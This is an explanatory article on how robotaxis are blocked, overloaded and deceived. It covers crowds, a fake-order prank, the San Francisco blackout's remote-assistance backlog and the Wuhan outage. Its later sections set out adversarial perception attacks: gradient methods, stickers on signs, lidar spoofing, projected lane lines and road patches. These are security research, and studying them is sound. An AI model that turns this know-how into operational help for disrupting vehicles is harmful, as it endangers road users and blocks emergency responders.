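*Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes an attack in May 2026 that lasted about 10 minutes. Two vandals shattered the robotaxi's windshield while Sherman Watson sat in the front passenger seat. He had no way to sound the horn, and customer service did not move the car.

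Passengers draw different conclusions from such an experience. Five men on e-bikes surrounded Anders Sorman-Nilsson's Waymo in Los Angeles and banged on the windows for about five minutes. He told Griffith that he felt safe, partly because the cameras were recording and partly because a human driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet. Amina Green, who filmed two men blocking her car in 2024, felt like "a sitting duck" but still preferred Waymo to her previous drivers from ride-hailing apps.

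Waymo called the January attack a rare occurrence. Such attacks are surely rare compared with the 15 million trips it gave in 2025, though the company doesn't seem to publish a count of them.

Crowds exploit the same behavior, usually with empty cars. In 2025 people in San Francisco's Marina District sat on a Waymo and jumped off its roof while others cheered, and at one point three of the company's cars were stalled. Wang, in *Waymos stalled, confused in San Francisco*, reports that police arrived just before 2 a.m., cleared a path and confirmed no arrests. Mollman (2024), in *Videos show San Francisco crowd destroying Waymo robotaxi*, reports that a crowd surrounded an empty Waymo during Lunar New Year celebrations in Chinatown in February 2024, broke its windows and threw in a firework, which burned the car out. According to SFist, people also burned Waymos during the Los Angeles protests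 of June 2025. A car that gives way stays where it is while people attack it. A human driver might have pushed out of the crowd early on, or might have become stuck too and been at risk of injury.

These attackers also change the calculation, because the game assumes that a pedestrian wants to cross the road, whereas the man who stopped Fulop's car wanted it to stay. If somebody values blocking a car as much as an hour of free time, the benefit is 3,600 seconds instead of 5. Even if a collision counts as a loss of a million seconds, the car would have to drive on instead of giving way about once in 280 encounters to deter them, some 700 times as often as for the pedestrian in a hurry.

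Their motives vary, and some are political. Nordhoff (2023), in *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)*, analyzed 325 public comments that San Franciscans sent to the state regulator and found many of the same complaints that the coning activists had made. Nordhoff argues that such resistance can reflect legitimate concerns and should not be treated as mere misbehavior. That seems fair for the people who sent comments, but less so for a man who punches a car's windows.

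### Do people take more advantage of robotaxis than of human drivers?

There is some evidence that human drivers leave less space when they cut in front of a Waymo. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compares human drivers' lane changes into the space ahead of other vehicles, using 25,906 short recordings made by Waymo's cars. The recordings contained 706 such cut-ins in front of the Waymo and 3,172 in front of human-driven vehicles nearby. The median gap was 7.58 meters in front of the Waymo and 9.57 meters in front of the others. Among vehicles traveling at similar speeds, the difference was slightly smaller, at 7.51 against 9.25 meters.

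Two meters is less than half a car length, and some of the details don't suggest bullying. Gaps of under 5 meters, the most dangerous kind, were rarer in front of the Waymo, at 9.1% of cut-ins compared with 14.4%. The median driver who cut in was also going 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo, so the gap was typically widening and less risky than its length suggests.

The researchers cannot observe what the drivers were thinking. Some may have known that the Waymo would let them in, while others may have responded unconsciously to its smooth braking. Waymo's cars also leave more room ahead, and this could itself change which gaps drivers take. The dataset dates from 2021 or earlier, when few drivers had much experience of robotaxis, so drivers in San Francisco today may behave differently.

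Passengers in China described something similar in interviews for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026). One said that the car doesn't dare to compete for lanes, so "other cars dare to cut in front of it." Another complained that in Wuhan the car kept braking hard as other drivers changed lanes.

The evidence on pedestrians is thinner. Camara and Fox cite a questionnaire and a video analysis, both suggesting that people may take advantage of automated vehicles once they understand them. There is no count comparing how often people step out in front of robotaxis and ordinary cars on the same streets. Waymo's cameras must have recorded enough encounters to settle the question, at least for its own cars. Waymo's service has clearly not frozen in the way Millard-Ball's model allows. Most pedestrians either haven't learned that robotaxis will give way or don't care to exploit it,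 and human drivers nearby still make stepping into the road dangerous.

### Driving more assertively

Human drivers deal with a stream of pedestrians by creeping forward until somebody lets them through. A robotaxi could do the same. According to SFist, Waymo's software has already become somewhat more aggressive and human-like, though it remains very cautious around crosswalks. Creeping raises the *q* that pedestrians perceive, even though the car isn't meant to hit them, but anyone who has watched it stop at the last moment knows this is a bluff.

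Software can also become too aggressive. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018) observed in *Courteous Autonomous Cars* that once planners began to account for how people react, the cars started cutting drivers off and inching into intersections to go first. A planner that minimizes only its own car's costs will do this because it can usually rely on the other driver to brake. They added a courtesy term to the planner's costs, equal to the extra inconvenience the car causes another driver, multiplied by a weight the designer chooses. In simulation, a larger weight made the car leave more space when it merged. This makes assertiveness adjustable, but the simulations involved other cars, where a misjudgment usually damages vehicles, and they don't show what weight would be right near pedestrians.

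In Britain, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission have considered that harder case. Highways Magazine's *Driverless car consultation sparks debate* reports that they asked whether an automated vehicle should ever "edge through" pedestrians. But the person in the way may be confused, or may use a wheelchair that has got stuck. Someone like Fulop's attacker would stand his ground, and the car would have to stop anyway.

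Caution around other drivers may create a need for more caution. Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that automated cars keep at least 2 extra meters of buffer on highways, to allow for the shorter gaps they face. This helps avoid collisions, but a longer gap also encourages other drivers to cut in.

### Small penalties

Camara and Fox propose replacing the rare collision with frequent minor unpleasantness. If the car always penalizes pedestrians who take advantage of it, the penalty only has to outweigh the 5 seconds they save. Their suggestions include sounding the horn, spraying water, showing the offender on a video billboard, and driving close enough to invade the person's personal space, which for most people extends about 1.2 meters.

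The legal position is unclear, as they acknowledge, because engineers have almost no precedent for a machine that deliberately makes members of the public worse off. The car would also punish people who had every right to cross. Moving toward someone at close range to make them uncomfortable leaves little margin for safety if they slip or stumble. The horn is the mildest option, and many human drivers already use it this way, but someone trying to provoke a reaction would probably enjoy making the car honk.

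### Cameras and prosecution

Punishing people afterward doesn't make the car any less cautious. Selika Josiah Talbott, a transportation policy expert whom Wang interviewed about the Marina crowd, wants the police to be very strict, at least at first, to send a message. Robotaxis also have cameras on every side, which can provide excellent evidence.

Watson's case shows how this can fail. According to Barmann, Waymo refused to give Watson the footage of the attack, and the police classed the crime only as malicious mischief. They could not seek a warrant for the video unless Waymo, as the owner of the damaged car, wanted to press charges. Waymo therefore controlled both the evidence and the decision to press charges, although Watson had the most to fear. A rule that riders can obtain footage of attacks on them would fix part of this problem fairly cheaply, but wider use of the recordings would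 add to the complaints about surveillance.

Enforcement against people who step out just to save time is harder to defend. Millard-Ball foresaw that cities might fence off sidewalks and crack down on jaywalking to keep automated traffic moving. He also described how cities could instead give busy streets over to pedestrians and have cars drop passengers off at the edge.

### An escape mode

Fulop wants Waymo to drop its policy of not intervening when a hostile person threatens the riders. SFist objects that a car trying to get away might hit the attacker or a passerby. Staff watching through cameras could mistake a drunk leaning on the hood for an attacker, and a passenger with an emergency button could press it out of impatience. Letting a rider take the wheel would put a frightened and possibly drunk person in control, and would be impossible in a model without a steering wheel.

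A more limited version avoids most of this. The car could back away whenever the road behind it is clear, even with someone at the front bumper, and riders could have a button that sounds the horn and calls the police. Backing away would not have helped Sorman-Nilsson, whose car had men on all sides, but it might have shortened Fulop's six minutes, since he faced one man who kept moving around the car. Waymo has not said publicly whether its cars can already reverse in this situation. If they can, the safe distance the software keeps from people presumably prevents them from doing so, and reducing that distance during an attack would mean accepting some risk of running over the attacker's foot.

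## Disabling many cars at once

A cone or a man who refuses to move stops one car, but the biggest stoppages so far, which didn't require anyone to touch a car, affected dozens or hundreds of robotaxis within about an hour.

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault or event disables many vehicles at the same time. Each robotaxi has its own sensors and computer and drives separately, but the whole fleet depends on the same dispatch service, remote assistants, mobile networks, software and maps. In August 2024 a map fault led Baidu to suspend its Apollo Go service in Wuhan, China, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026).

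In a fleet of 800 robotaxis, each car might be out of action for one hour in every thousand. If the cars fail independently, fewer than one is stuck at any moment on average, and the chance that ten are stuck at once is well under one in ten million. If one shared fault causes all the lost hours, the average stays the same, but all 800 cars stop together for an hour about every six weeks. An operator that measured availability car by car would get the same figure in both cases, although the shared fault would be far worse for the city.

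### Fifty orders to a dead end

Riley Walz, a 23-year-old software engineer, organized the fifty-car prank in July 2025. *Road to nowhere* (Bedigan, 2025) quotes the account he posted on X that October. The group met at dusk on what Walz called San Francisco's longest dead-end street, and nobody got into the cars they had ordered. Three or four human drivers came by, laughed and drove around the robotaxis. The cars left after about 10 minutes, and Waymo charged a $5 no-show fee. Waymo's overnight shutdown covered only two blocks, so the rest of the city kept its service.

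Walz called it the first "Waymo DDOS," after the distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many computers send a website ordinary-looking requests until it can't serve real visitors. The comparison fits because every order was valid and no car malfunctioned. The dispatch system apparently handled each order separately, without checking whether the street had room for all the cars.

The comparison with website attacks works less well for cost. People who attack websites often use hijacked computers, which cost them very little, whereas each of Walz's requests took a person, an account and a $5 fee, for a total of $250. If each car lost half an hour, including the drive there and back, the prank used up 25 hours of driving. At roughly $360 in fares per car per day, that is about $375 in lost fares, so the fees may have covered two-thirds of the loss.

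Walz thought that Waymo had handled the prank well, and that it wasn't much different from the end of a big concert. Both produce a burst of orders, but concertgoers get into the cars and leave. Stopping pickups within two blocks is a crude response that works in both cases, though it also prevents people nearby who really want a ride from getting one there. Waymo did not respond to Hong's request for comment, so the details, including how many cars arrived, come only from Walz.

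### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 PM.

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes the car also sends a request to remote assistance to confirm that it can safely go, and waits for the answer. This worked for the first five hours. At about 3 PM Waymo began calling some cars back because its own facilities were losing power. At about 5 PM confirmation requests rose well above their usual level, answers took longer, and some cars remained stopped at dark intersections. The filing contains no explanation of why the trouble began then, though it was also getting dark.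 At about 5:55 PM Waymo suspended rides and began parking the cars or bringing them in more quickly. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published within days of the blackout, reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. It also explains that Waymo introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution in its early days, and that they had worked in smaller outages. But a fleet ten times as large sends roughly ten times as many requests during the same blackout, all from the same few square miles.

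Over those 11 hours the fleet had 1,593 stoppage events, California's reporting term for stops of 120 seconds or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. This figure counts stops, so a car that got stuck at five intersections counts five times. Only 829 Waymos were in the area at any point, so the average was just under two stops per car. People often misreport the figure as 1,500 stalled cars, as does SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, in its summary of a city hearing on the blackout.

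In more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and staff or first responders moved the remaining cars manually. This closely matches SFCTA's count of at least 63 manual retrievals, which is just under 4% of the 1,593 stops.

The total could overstate or understate how much the cars disrupted traffic. It includes cars waiting in ordinary congestion or behind another stationary vehicle, and some of the cars that people retrieved had already parked out of the way. Waymo also says that only an expert review of each stop could establish for certain whether the car needed the help it received. But a two-minute stop counts the same as a forty-minute one. The filing gives no durations, and at the hearing in March 2026 Waymo's representatives declined to say how long the cars had obstructed traffic.

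How long the cars stay disabled matters because they can obstruct emergency services. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymos directly did so. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. First responders moved at least two cars themselves.

KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and were once on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo attributed the slow hotline to the same surge in requests that had delayed the cars. The blackout had therefore both stalled the cars and tied up the phone line firefighters were supposed to use to get them moved. Waymo's Sam Cooper conceded at the hearing that "we did not perform well in that regard."

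### How a small overload grows

A small example shows how quickly such a service can fall behind. Suppose that 10 remote assistants each take 30 seconds on average to answer a request. Together they can clear 20 a minute. If requests arrive at random and the time per answer varies in the way that standard queueing formulas assume, the waits are as follows:

| Requests per minute | Share of capacity | Average wait for an assistant |
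|---|---|---|
| 16 | 80% | About 6 seconds |
| 19 | 95% | About 50 seconds |
| 24 | 120% | Grows without limit; 12 minutes after an hour |

When 24 requests arrive each minute, the assistants fall behind by four a minute. After 10 minutes, 40 requests are waiting and a new one waits two minutes for an assistant. From then on, every car that needs an answer becomes a stoppage event. After an hour the backlog is 240 requests, or 12 minutes of work for the whole team. If the rate then falls back to 16 a minute, the assistants need another hour to clear the backlog.

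Stopped cars make this worse by blocking other robotaxis, as Smith noticed during the blackout. Some of the cars behind will send requests of their own. If every three requests lead to one more, and those extra requests have the same effect, then 16 original requests a minute become

16 × (1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + …) = 24.

The same 10 assistants who were answering within seconds now fall further behind every minute. The one-in-three ratio is also unlikely to stay fixed, because a car blocks hardly anyone if it waits six seconds but may block a whole street if it waits 12 minutes. A short burst of requests can therefore start a jam that sustains itself after the burst has ended.

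The order in which assistants answer requests also matters. If they take the oldest first, they may spend their time on cars that cannot move because another robotaxi is in front of them, when answering the car at the front might free five. Smith suspects that much of the industry lacks good systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, and notes that this is hard to fix if the software treats each car as independent of the rest. Waymo told the hearing that it had since created a kind of triage for operational problems.

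It is unknown how many of Waymo's 70 or so assistants were available for San Francisco that evening. At 30 seconds a request, all 70 could clear 140 requests a minute, or 8,400 an hour. That is more than the number of dark signals that Waymo says its cars crossed all day, so one quick question per intersection cannot easily explain the backlog. More likely, the answers took much longer than 30 seconds, the cars sent repeated requests, or only some of the 70 could help.

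According to SFCTA, Waymo's representatives declined to tell the supervisors the ratio of remote operators to cars or when the company would add capacity. If Waymo keeps one operator for every 43 cars, it will need about 465 on duty for the 20,000 cars it plans to have by the end of 2027. That ratio is evidently adequate on an ordinary day, when Phoenix may be busy while San Francisco is quiet, but it is less adequate when a quarter of the fleet has the same problem at once.

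Before Waymo gave its explanation, Smith had suggested that the power cut might have taken down the wireless links, or that the cars might have been rejecting the assistants' advice. Waymo pointed to the backlog but didn't say whether the mobile networks kept working.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main fix is to reduce the number of confirmation requests its cars send by letting staff mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context for a dark signal. An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so they can act sooner than they did in December, when 55 minutes passed between the surge and the suspension. Cooper said Waymo now keeps a line of communication open during large events. The company has also given its hotline dispatchers more training.

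Reducing the requests is probably the best of these measures. In the example above, if each car sends half as many requests, the total falls from 24 a minute to 12 and the queue almost disappears. Fewer checks will mean more mistakes if assistants regularly stopped cars from entering an intersection at the wrong moment, but will reduce safety very little if they almost always approved. Waymo has not published the share of requests that its assistants turned down.

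The new measures also address only dark traffic lights. An earthquake or evacuation would raise other questions, and the phone networks might be down too. Smith and Matt Wansley have called for emergency planning that covers lost communications, overwhelmed assistants and retrieval crews, and roads blocked by automated vehicles. They want local officials involved because they are often among the best informed people in the field but have the least power over it.

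### The Wuhan outage

Wuhan's police began receiving calls about stationary Apollo Go cars at 8:57 PM on March 31, 2026, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) describes cars stopped in fast lanes and in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing.

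A traffic officer put the number of stalled cars at 100 or more, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), while Carscoops reports around 200. Singh, in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, puts the local fleet at more than 1,000 cars, but Sing Tao Headline's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026) puts it at about 400. On these figures, the outage may have stopped between a tenth and half of the fleet.

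The police reported no injuries, but other drivers rear-ended some of the cars. The risk of such a collision is much greater on an elevated expressway than at a dark intersection in San Francisco, where traffic is already slow. The passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step out into traffic.

One of them, Lu Guanggu, spent nearly two hours on a trip that normally takes 20 minutes, as Wang reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. His car had stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？* adds that large trucks were passing on both sides and that his calls from the car's emergency button and rear screen did not get through. Eventually the in-car emergency system responded and the car drove itself to the side of the road. The car could therefore still drive, and its sensors and motor had presumably been working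 while it stood in the lane.

The cause of the outage is still unconfirmed. In their preliminary statement, the police called it a "system failure", which could cover many causes. The most specific explanation appeared about a month later. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝*, which summarizes reports by Nikkei Asia and Reuters, says investigators had preliminarily concluded that Baidu's engineers ordered the cars to stop where they were, in traffic, to collect data. Carscoops gives the same account and attributes it to an unnamed source.

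Others blame a lost connection. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's central systems was more likely than a fault in the driving software. An automated message in Lu's car had also mentioned a "network issue." ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) presents the lost connection as the established cause but names no source for it. An industry insider quoted by HK01 suggested that an unexpected event had triggered a safety self-check. The insider did not identify the event, so this account could be compatible with either of the other explanations.

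The engineers' command seems somewhat more likely to be the cause, because that account is said to come from the investigation, while Zhu commented within a day or so of the outage. But the account reached the public second-hand and anonymously. A city transport official promised in April that the findings would be public, and the final report was due by the end of May. In early September, FintecDaily found that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed.

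The two explanations call for different remedies. If the cars lost their connection, they should have been able to get to the roadside by themselves, as Zhu argues. A Chinese national standard, which reached its final draft in June, would require cars to cope on their own when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. If engineers told the cars to stop, a better response to lost signals would not have helped, because the connection was working. Baidu would instead need to limit the commands themselves. For example, it could try each one on a single parked car first and program the cars to reject any command to stop in a fast lane.

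Baidu's service in Wuhan stayed shut for four months, and China suspended new robotaxi permits nationwide during that time, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage*. The cars returned to a few outlying districts in early August. According to FintecDaily, Apollo Go updated its user agreement later that month to list network faults, hacking and power failures as known risks that passengers accept by ordering a car.

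### Is a car that waits for help still level 4?

Under SAE's standard for driving automation, a level 3 system drives, but a person must be ready to take over when alerted. A level 4 system must work without that person, which includes reaching a minimal risk condition by itself when it cannot continue. Robotaxi companies describe their cars as level 4, which is their basis for running them with nobody at the wheel.

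Smith argues that the classification should depend on what the car does while it waits for remote assistance. If it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition, it belongs in level 4. If it pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, level 3 is arguably the better description, because the car is relying on a person to get it out of a situation it was supposed to handle.

However, a waiting car may already meet the level 4 requirements, since SAE accepts some stops in the travel lane. Level 3 also assumes that somebody is ready to take over the driving, whereas Waymo's assistants only give advice. In over 96% of the blackout's stoppage events, the car then drove on by itself. Calling such a car level 3 would wrongly imply that it has a human backup driver. HK01's insider goes further and claims that stopping in place was mandatory for level 4 cars in San Francisco.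 That is overstated, because a level 4 car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition, and parking at the curb also counts as one.

Smith has the stronger case on substance. Many careful human drivers would pause for six seconds at a dark intersection, but none would wait 12 minutes with a clear road ahead. The label is an awkward way to express this, because under Smith's test the same software could drop from level 4 to level 3 within hours if the assistants fell behind. A more direct rule would limit how long a car may wait in a live lane. After that, the car would have to do something else, such as pull over or take its turn as at a four-way stop. This would have helped in San Francisco, and also in Wuhan if the cars there had only lost their connection.

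### Could somebody do it on purpose?

Walz has already done this on a small scale. To occupy 829 cars this way, a prankster would need 829 accounts, more than $4,000 for no-show fees, and hundreds of people who could keep the plan secret. Waymo would also have everyone's payment details. It could block pickups around the crowd, as it did in July 2025, or limit how many cars it sends to one street. The method seems unlikely to do much more than jam a street for an evening.

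Overloading the remote assistants would be harder than it looks from the blackout. If 300 people each put a cone on a car within the same hour, and each car sent one request, Waymo's 70 assistants would get five requests a minute and barely notice. The roadside crews would struggle much more, because somebody has to go to each car and remove the cone. At the average of about 20 minutes per car, 300 cars would take 100 hours of work. The assistants would be easier to overload if they were already busy. In the queueing example, adding three requests a minute to the existing 16 raises the average wait from 6 seconds to 50, so a prank could do real damage during a blackout even if it would be harmless on a normal night.

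An attacker could also try to cause the blackout. Anyone able to cut the power to a third of a city could do far more serious harm than stopping taxis, so stopping them is unlikely to be the reason for such an attack. But the stopped cars could make its effects worse by blocking ambulances and fire engines.

Breaking into a company's central systems takes much more skill than any of this, and it doesn't use the inputs that the cars normally accept from the public. Louay Abdelkader, a product manager at the vehicle-software company QNX, told Hong that AI has made it much faster to find and exploit vulnerabilities. Abdelkader has a commercial interest in the subject, but Hong also reports a broader view among experts that attackers are more likely to target the systems around the cars than to take over the steering.

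If the account of the engineers' command in Wuhan is correct, employees with ordinary access stopped at least 100 cars on busy roads without meaning any harm, and an intruder with the same access could presumably do it again. Requiring a second employee to approve any command to more than a handful of moving cars would make both the mistake and the attack harder.

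## Deceiving the sensors and the driving software

Cones, crowds and fake orders all stop cars that perceive the street correctly. For about a decade, security researchers have also studied attacks that make a car misperceive the street. These attacks take far more skill than coning, but they could do more harm, because a car that fails to detect a pedestrian may not stop. Many work very well on one piece of software in a laboratory, but far fewer have worked on a whole vehicle.

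### Small changes that add up

Developers train an image-recognition model by measuring its error on labeled pictures and adjusting the model until the error falls. An attacker can instead leave the model alone and adjust a picture until the error rises, which produces an adversarial example.

Let *x* be the picture, stored as a long list of brightness values, *y* the correct label, and *J* the model's error. The attacker looks for the change *δ* that makes

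*J*(*x* + *δ*, *y*)

as large as possible, while changing no single value by more than a limit *ε*. The limit keeps the change too faint for a person to notice. The simplest method, the fast gradient sign method, does this in one step:

*x*′ = *x* + *ε* × sign(∇*J*)

The gradient, ∇*J*, shows whether raising each brightness value would increase or reduce the error. The method then changes every value by the full *ε* in the direction that increases the error. A stronger method, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps, recalculates the gradient after each one and cuts any change larger than *ε* back to *ε*.

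Such faint changes matter because there are so many of them. A color picture of 640 by 640 pixels has about 1.2 million brightness values. If each change moves the model's score by a millionth in the same direction, the score moves by 1.2, which may be enough to make the model mistake a stop sign for background.

In *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems*, Al Islam and El-Wakeel (2026) tried both methods on a Duckiebot, a small robot car that sends its camera images to a server for object detection. Without an attack, 73% of the detector's reports were correct, and it found 68% of the objects present. With changes of at most 4% of the brightness range, the one-step method cut these figures to 38% and 46%, and the many-step method cut them to 22% and 15%.

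These attackers had two advantages that a stranger on the street lacks. They knew the detector's internal parameters (white-box access), and they altered the images after the camera had taken them. Anyone who can alter images inside a robotaxi's computer has already broken into it and could probably interfere more directly, such as by changing the steering commands.

### From pixels to stickers

An attacker outside the car can change only its surroundings. A printed pattern on a sign covers a few pixels of the camera image when the car is 50 meters away and thousands when it is close. The viewing angle and light also change as the car approaches, and printers reproduce colors imperfectly, so a pattern that works in one photograph may fail in the next.

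Researchers deal with this by simulating a range of distances, angles and lighting conditions, and optimizing the pattern to cause the most error on average across them. They also don't try to make the change invisible. A physical patch can have any colors, but it has to stay within a small area, such as part of a sign.

The best-known demonstration dates from 2018, when Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on stop signs to keep object-detection software from recognizing the signs. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) gives the original success rates as 63.5% on the model that the stickers targeted and 18.9% on other models. The lower figure is more relevant to a commercial car, because its maker keeps the model secret, so an attacker has to design the stickers using a public model and hope that they also work on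 the car's.

### Other ways to create a false picture

*SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a review by Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), analyzes 121 papers on attacks against self-driving cars, drones and other robots, and on defenses. The attacks work at different stages, from sensing the street to applying the brakes.

Attacks on signs either hide a real sign or make the software detect a fake one. Zhang and colleagues note that hiding a stop sign matters most if the car has no map that lists it. Waymo's detailed maps should therefore give some protection, though not for temporary signs. Patterns on the road surface can shift where the software detects lane lines. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) cites a study in which road patches made a lane-centering system steer the car out of its lane before a driver would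 have had time to react.

A projector can produce similar patterns with light. The image leaves no evidence, and an attacker can flash it too briefly for some anomaly detectors to catch, although sunlight makes projection harder. Nguyen and colleagues projected false lane lines onto a track used by small robot cars, which then steered well away from their normal path. The cars traveled at 1 to 2 meters per second, and each relied on a single camera, so it had no other sensor to check the projection against.

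A lidar measures distance by timing how long its laser pulses take to return. In a spoofing attack, another laser sends pulses that resemble the returning ones, so the lidar records points where there is nothing. Enough points in the right arrangement look like a vehicle. Spoofing can also hide a real object by masking or overwriting its reflections.

Both versions are hard to carry out against a moving car because the attacker has to keep the laser on target. The laser can also usually inject only a limited number of points within a narrow angle. Zhang and colleagues report that faking an object within 5 meters of a modern lidar is difficult, because a real object that close would reflect a dense, detailed set of points. Newer lidars also vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognizable fingerprint, which makes the pulses harder to imitate.

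Other attacks target the software that tracks objects over time. A tracker links detections across successive images to estimate how each object is moving and to tolerate an occasional missed detection. An attacker who shifts the detected position of another car over a few images can give its track a false direction, and the error may persist after the interference ends. Zhang and colleagues tried a cruder version on recorded driving data. When they switched a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second, the tracker dropped the car's track and its history, so the software briefly had no prediction of where the car would go.

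The review also includes Ziwen Wan's research on how ordinary objects can make driving software brake or detour unnecessarily, without deceiving the sensors.

### Four cars on a parking roof

Wang and colleagues tested whether attacks on signs work on cars that people can buy. They borrowed or rented four of five recent models (the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson). To protect the manufacturers, they did not reveal which model they left out or which result belongs to which car. They drove each car at 5 mph across the roof of a parking structure toward a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign and checked whether the car's display showed the sign.

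The researchers recreated three published methods for hiding signs, including the 2018 stickers, and designed one version of each on each of two public models. Two of the cars recognized stop signs and three recognized speed limit signs, including one car that recognized both. This gave 30 combinations of attack version, car and sign, and the researchers tested each one three times.

The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked every time in the other two, both of which involved the same car's recognition of stop signs. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on models other than the one the attack targeted.

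The original results were a poor guide to which attack would work. The 2018 stickers, which had the lowest published success rate, produced one of the two successes. The method with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed on all four cars, even though its inventors had reported fooling a commercial vehicle. These results suggest that an attacker cannot know whether a sticker will work on a particular car without trying it.

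The slow speed probably helped the cars. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 meters, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 mph, so the software had about five times as long to detect the sign. The test covered only attacks that hide signs, and attacks that use fake signs may be considerably easier.

### A car that remembers the sign

While investigating why the attacks failed, Wang and colleagues found that some cars keep signs in memory. They put a sign in view of a parked car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove the car past where the sign had been. Three of the four cars treated the sign as present until they had passed that point. Ordinary object tracking typically drops an object within about three seconds.

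This makes hiding a sign much harder, because a single lapse is enough for the car to register it. Suppose that a car takes 20 images on its approach and that one clear image is enough. If a sticker hides the sign in 90% of images, and each image is an independent chance, the sticker succeeds throughout with probability

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, or about 12%.

Memory has the opposite effect on fake signs, because an attacker needs the car to detect one only once:

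| Success in each image | Real sign stays hidden in all 20 | Fake sign appears in at least one of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Practically never | 88% |
| 50% | About one time in a million | Almost always |
| 90% | 12% | Almost always |
| 99% | 82% | Almost always |

Two real images taken a twentieth of a second apart show the same sign at almost the same angle and in almost the same light, so a sticker that works in one will probably work in the next. If the images were perfectly correlated, the sticker would work in all 20 or in none, and its overall success rate would be 90%. The true rate should fall between that and the 12% expected if the images were independent.

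The success rate also varies with distance. Wang and colleagues' copy of the 2018 stickers, tested on the model it targeted, hid the sign in every image at 25 to 30 meters but in only 10% of images at 5 to 10 meters. The average over the whole approach was 56.8%, but the researchers estimated that the sign would stay hidden all the way only 6.6% of the time. Another method averaged 87.1%, close to the 90% in the example, and they estimated that it would succeed overall 45.1% of the time. These estimates are approximate because they treat successive stretches of road as independent.

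They also count an attack as a failure if the car detects the sign at any point before passing it. That is reasonable for a dashboard display, but a driverless car needs room to stop, at least about 9 meters at 25 mph. If a sticker hid the sign until the last 10 meters, the car might still stop in time, but the driver behind could have trouble doing so.

Memory cannot fully explain why the commercial cars did so well, because the only car without it resisted all six attacks, and the car that was fooled by two of them had it. Differences between the manufacturers' models and the public ones may matter just as much.

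### Attacking the whole driver

Even when an attack changes what a model detects, the car may not drive any differently. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks with misdetection rates above 70% had no effect on the complete system, because its other components compensated.

In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three complete driving agents in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Other researchers had entered these agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails, in a public competition. All three use cameras but not lidar, and none is known to control a real car. The attackers had white-box access to the agents' models but could not change the rest of the software.

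TCP and NEAT plan a list of points for the car to reach over the next moments, and a separate controller converts these points into steering, throttle and braking. The researchers designed a patch for the road surface that made the planned points bunch up near the car's current position, which causes the controller to stop the car. Rails produces driving commands directly, so for it they designed a patch that increased the braking command.

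The stopping patches worked on all three agents. For TCP, the researchers also tried a patch of random noise and one that did not allow for changes in lighting and color, and the car drove over both. They turned off the simulator's lighting effects on the successful patch. This made the attack easier, because sun and shade did not alter the patch's colors as they would on a real road.

Steering the car was much harder. On TCP and NEAT, patches changed the direction the model chose, but the cars stayed in their lanes. Both agents compare the model's plan with the next GPS point on the route and follow the GPS point if the two differ too much. When the researchers disabled this rule in TCP, the patch pushed the car out of its lane. NEAT stayed on course even without the rule, probably because of how its controller works. The researchers calculated that TCP's GPS rule alone made a steering attack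 impossible at at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

The GPS rules are simple, and their designers meant them to correct ordinary mistakes rather than to stop attackers. They work against the patch because it affects only the camera, while the rules use other information. But they give no protection against attacks that make the car stop, since a car that halts in its lane is still on its route. Coning is similar, in that the easiest thing to make the car do is also what its safeguards are least likely to prevent.

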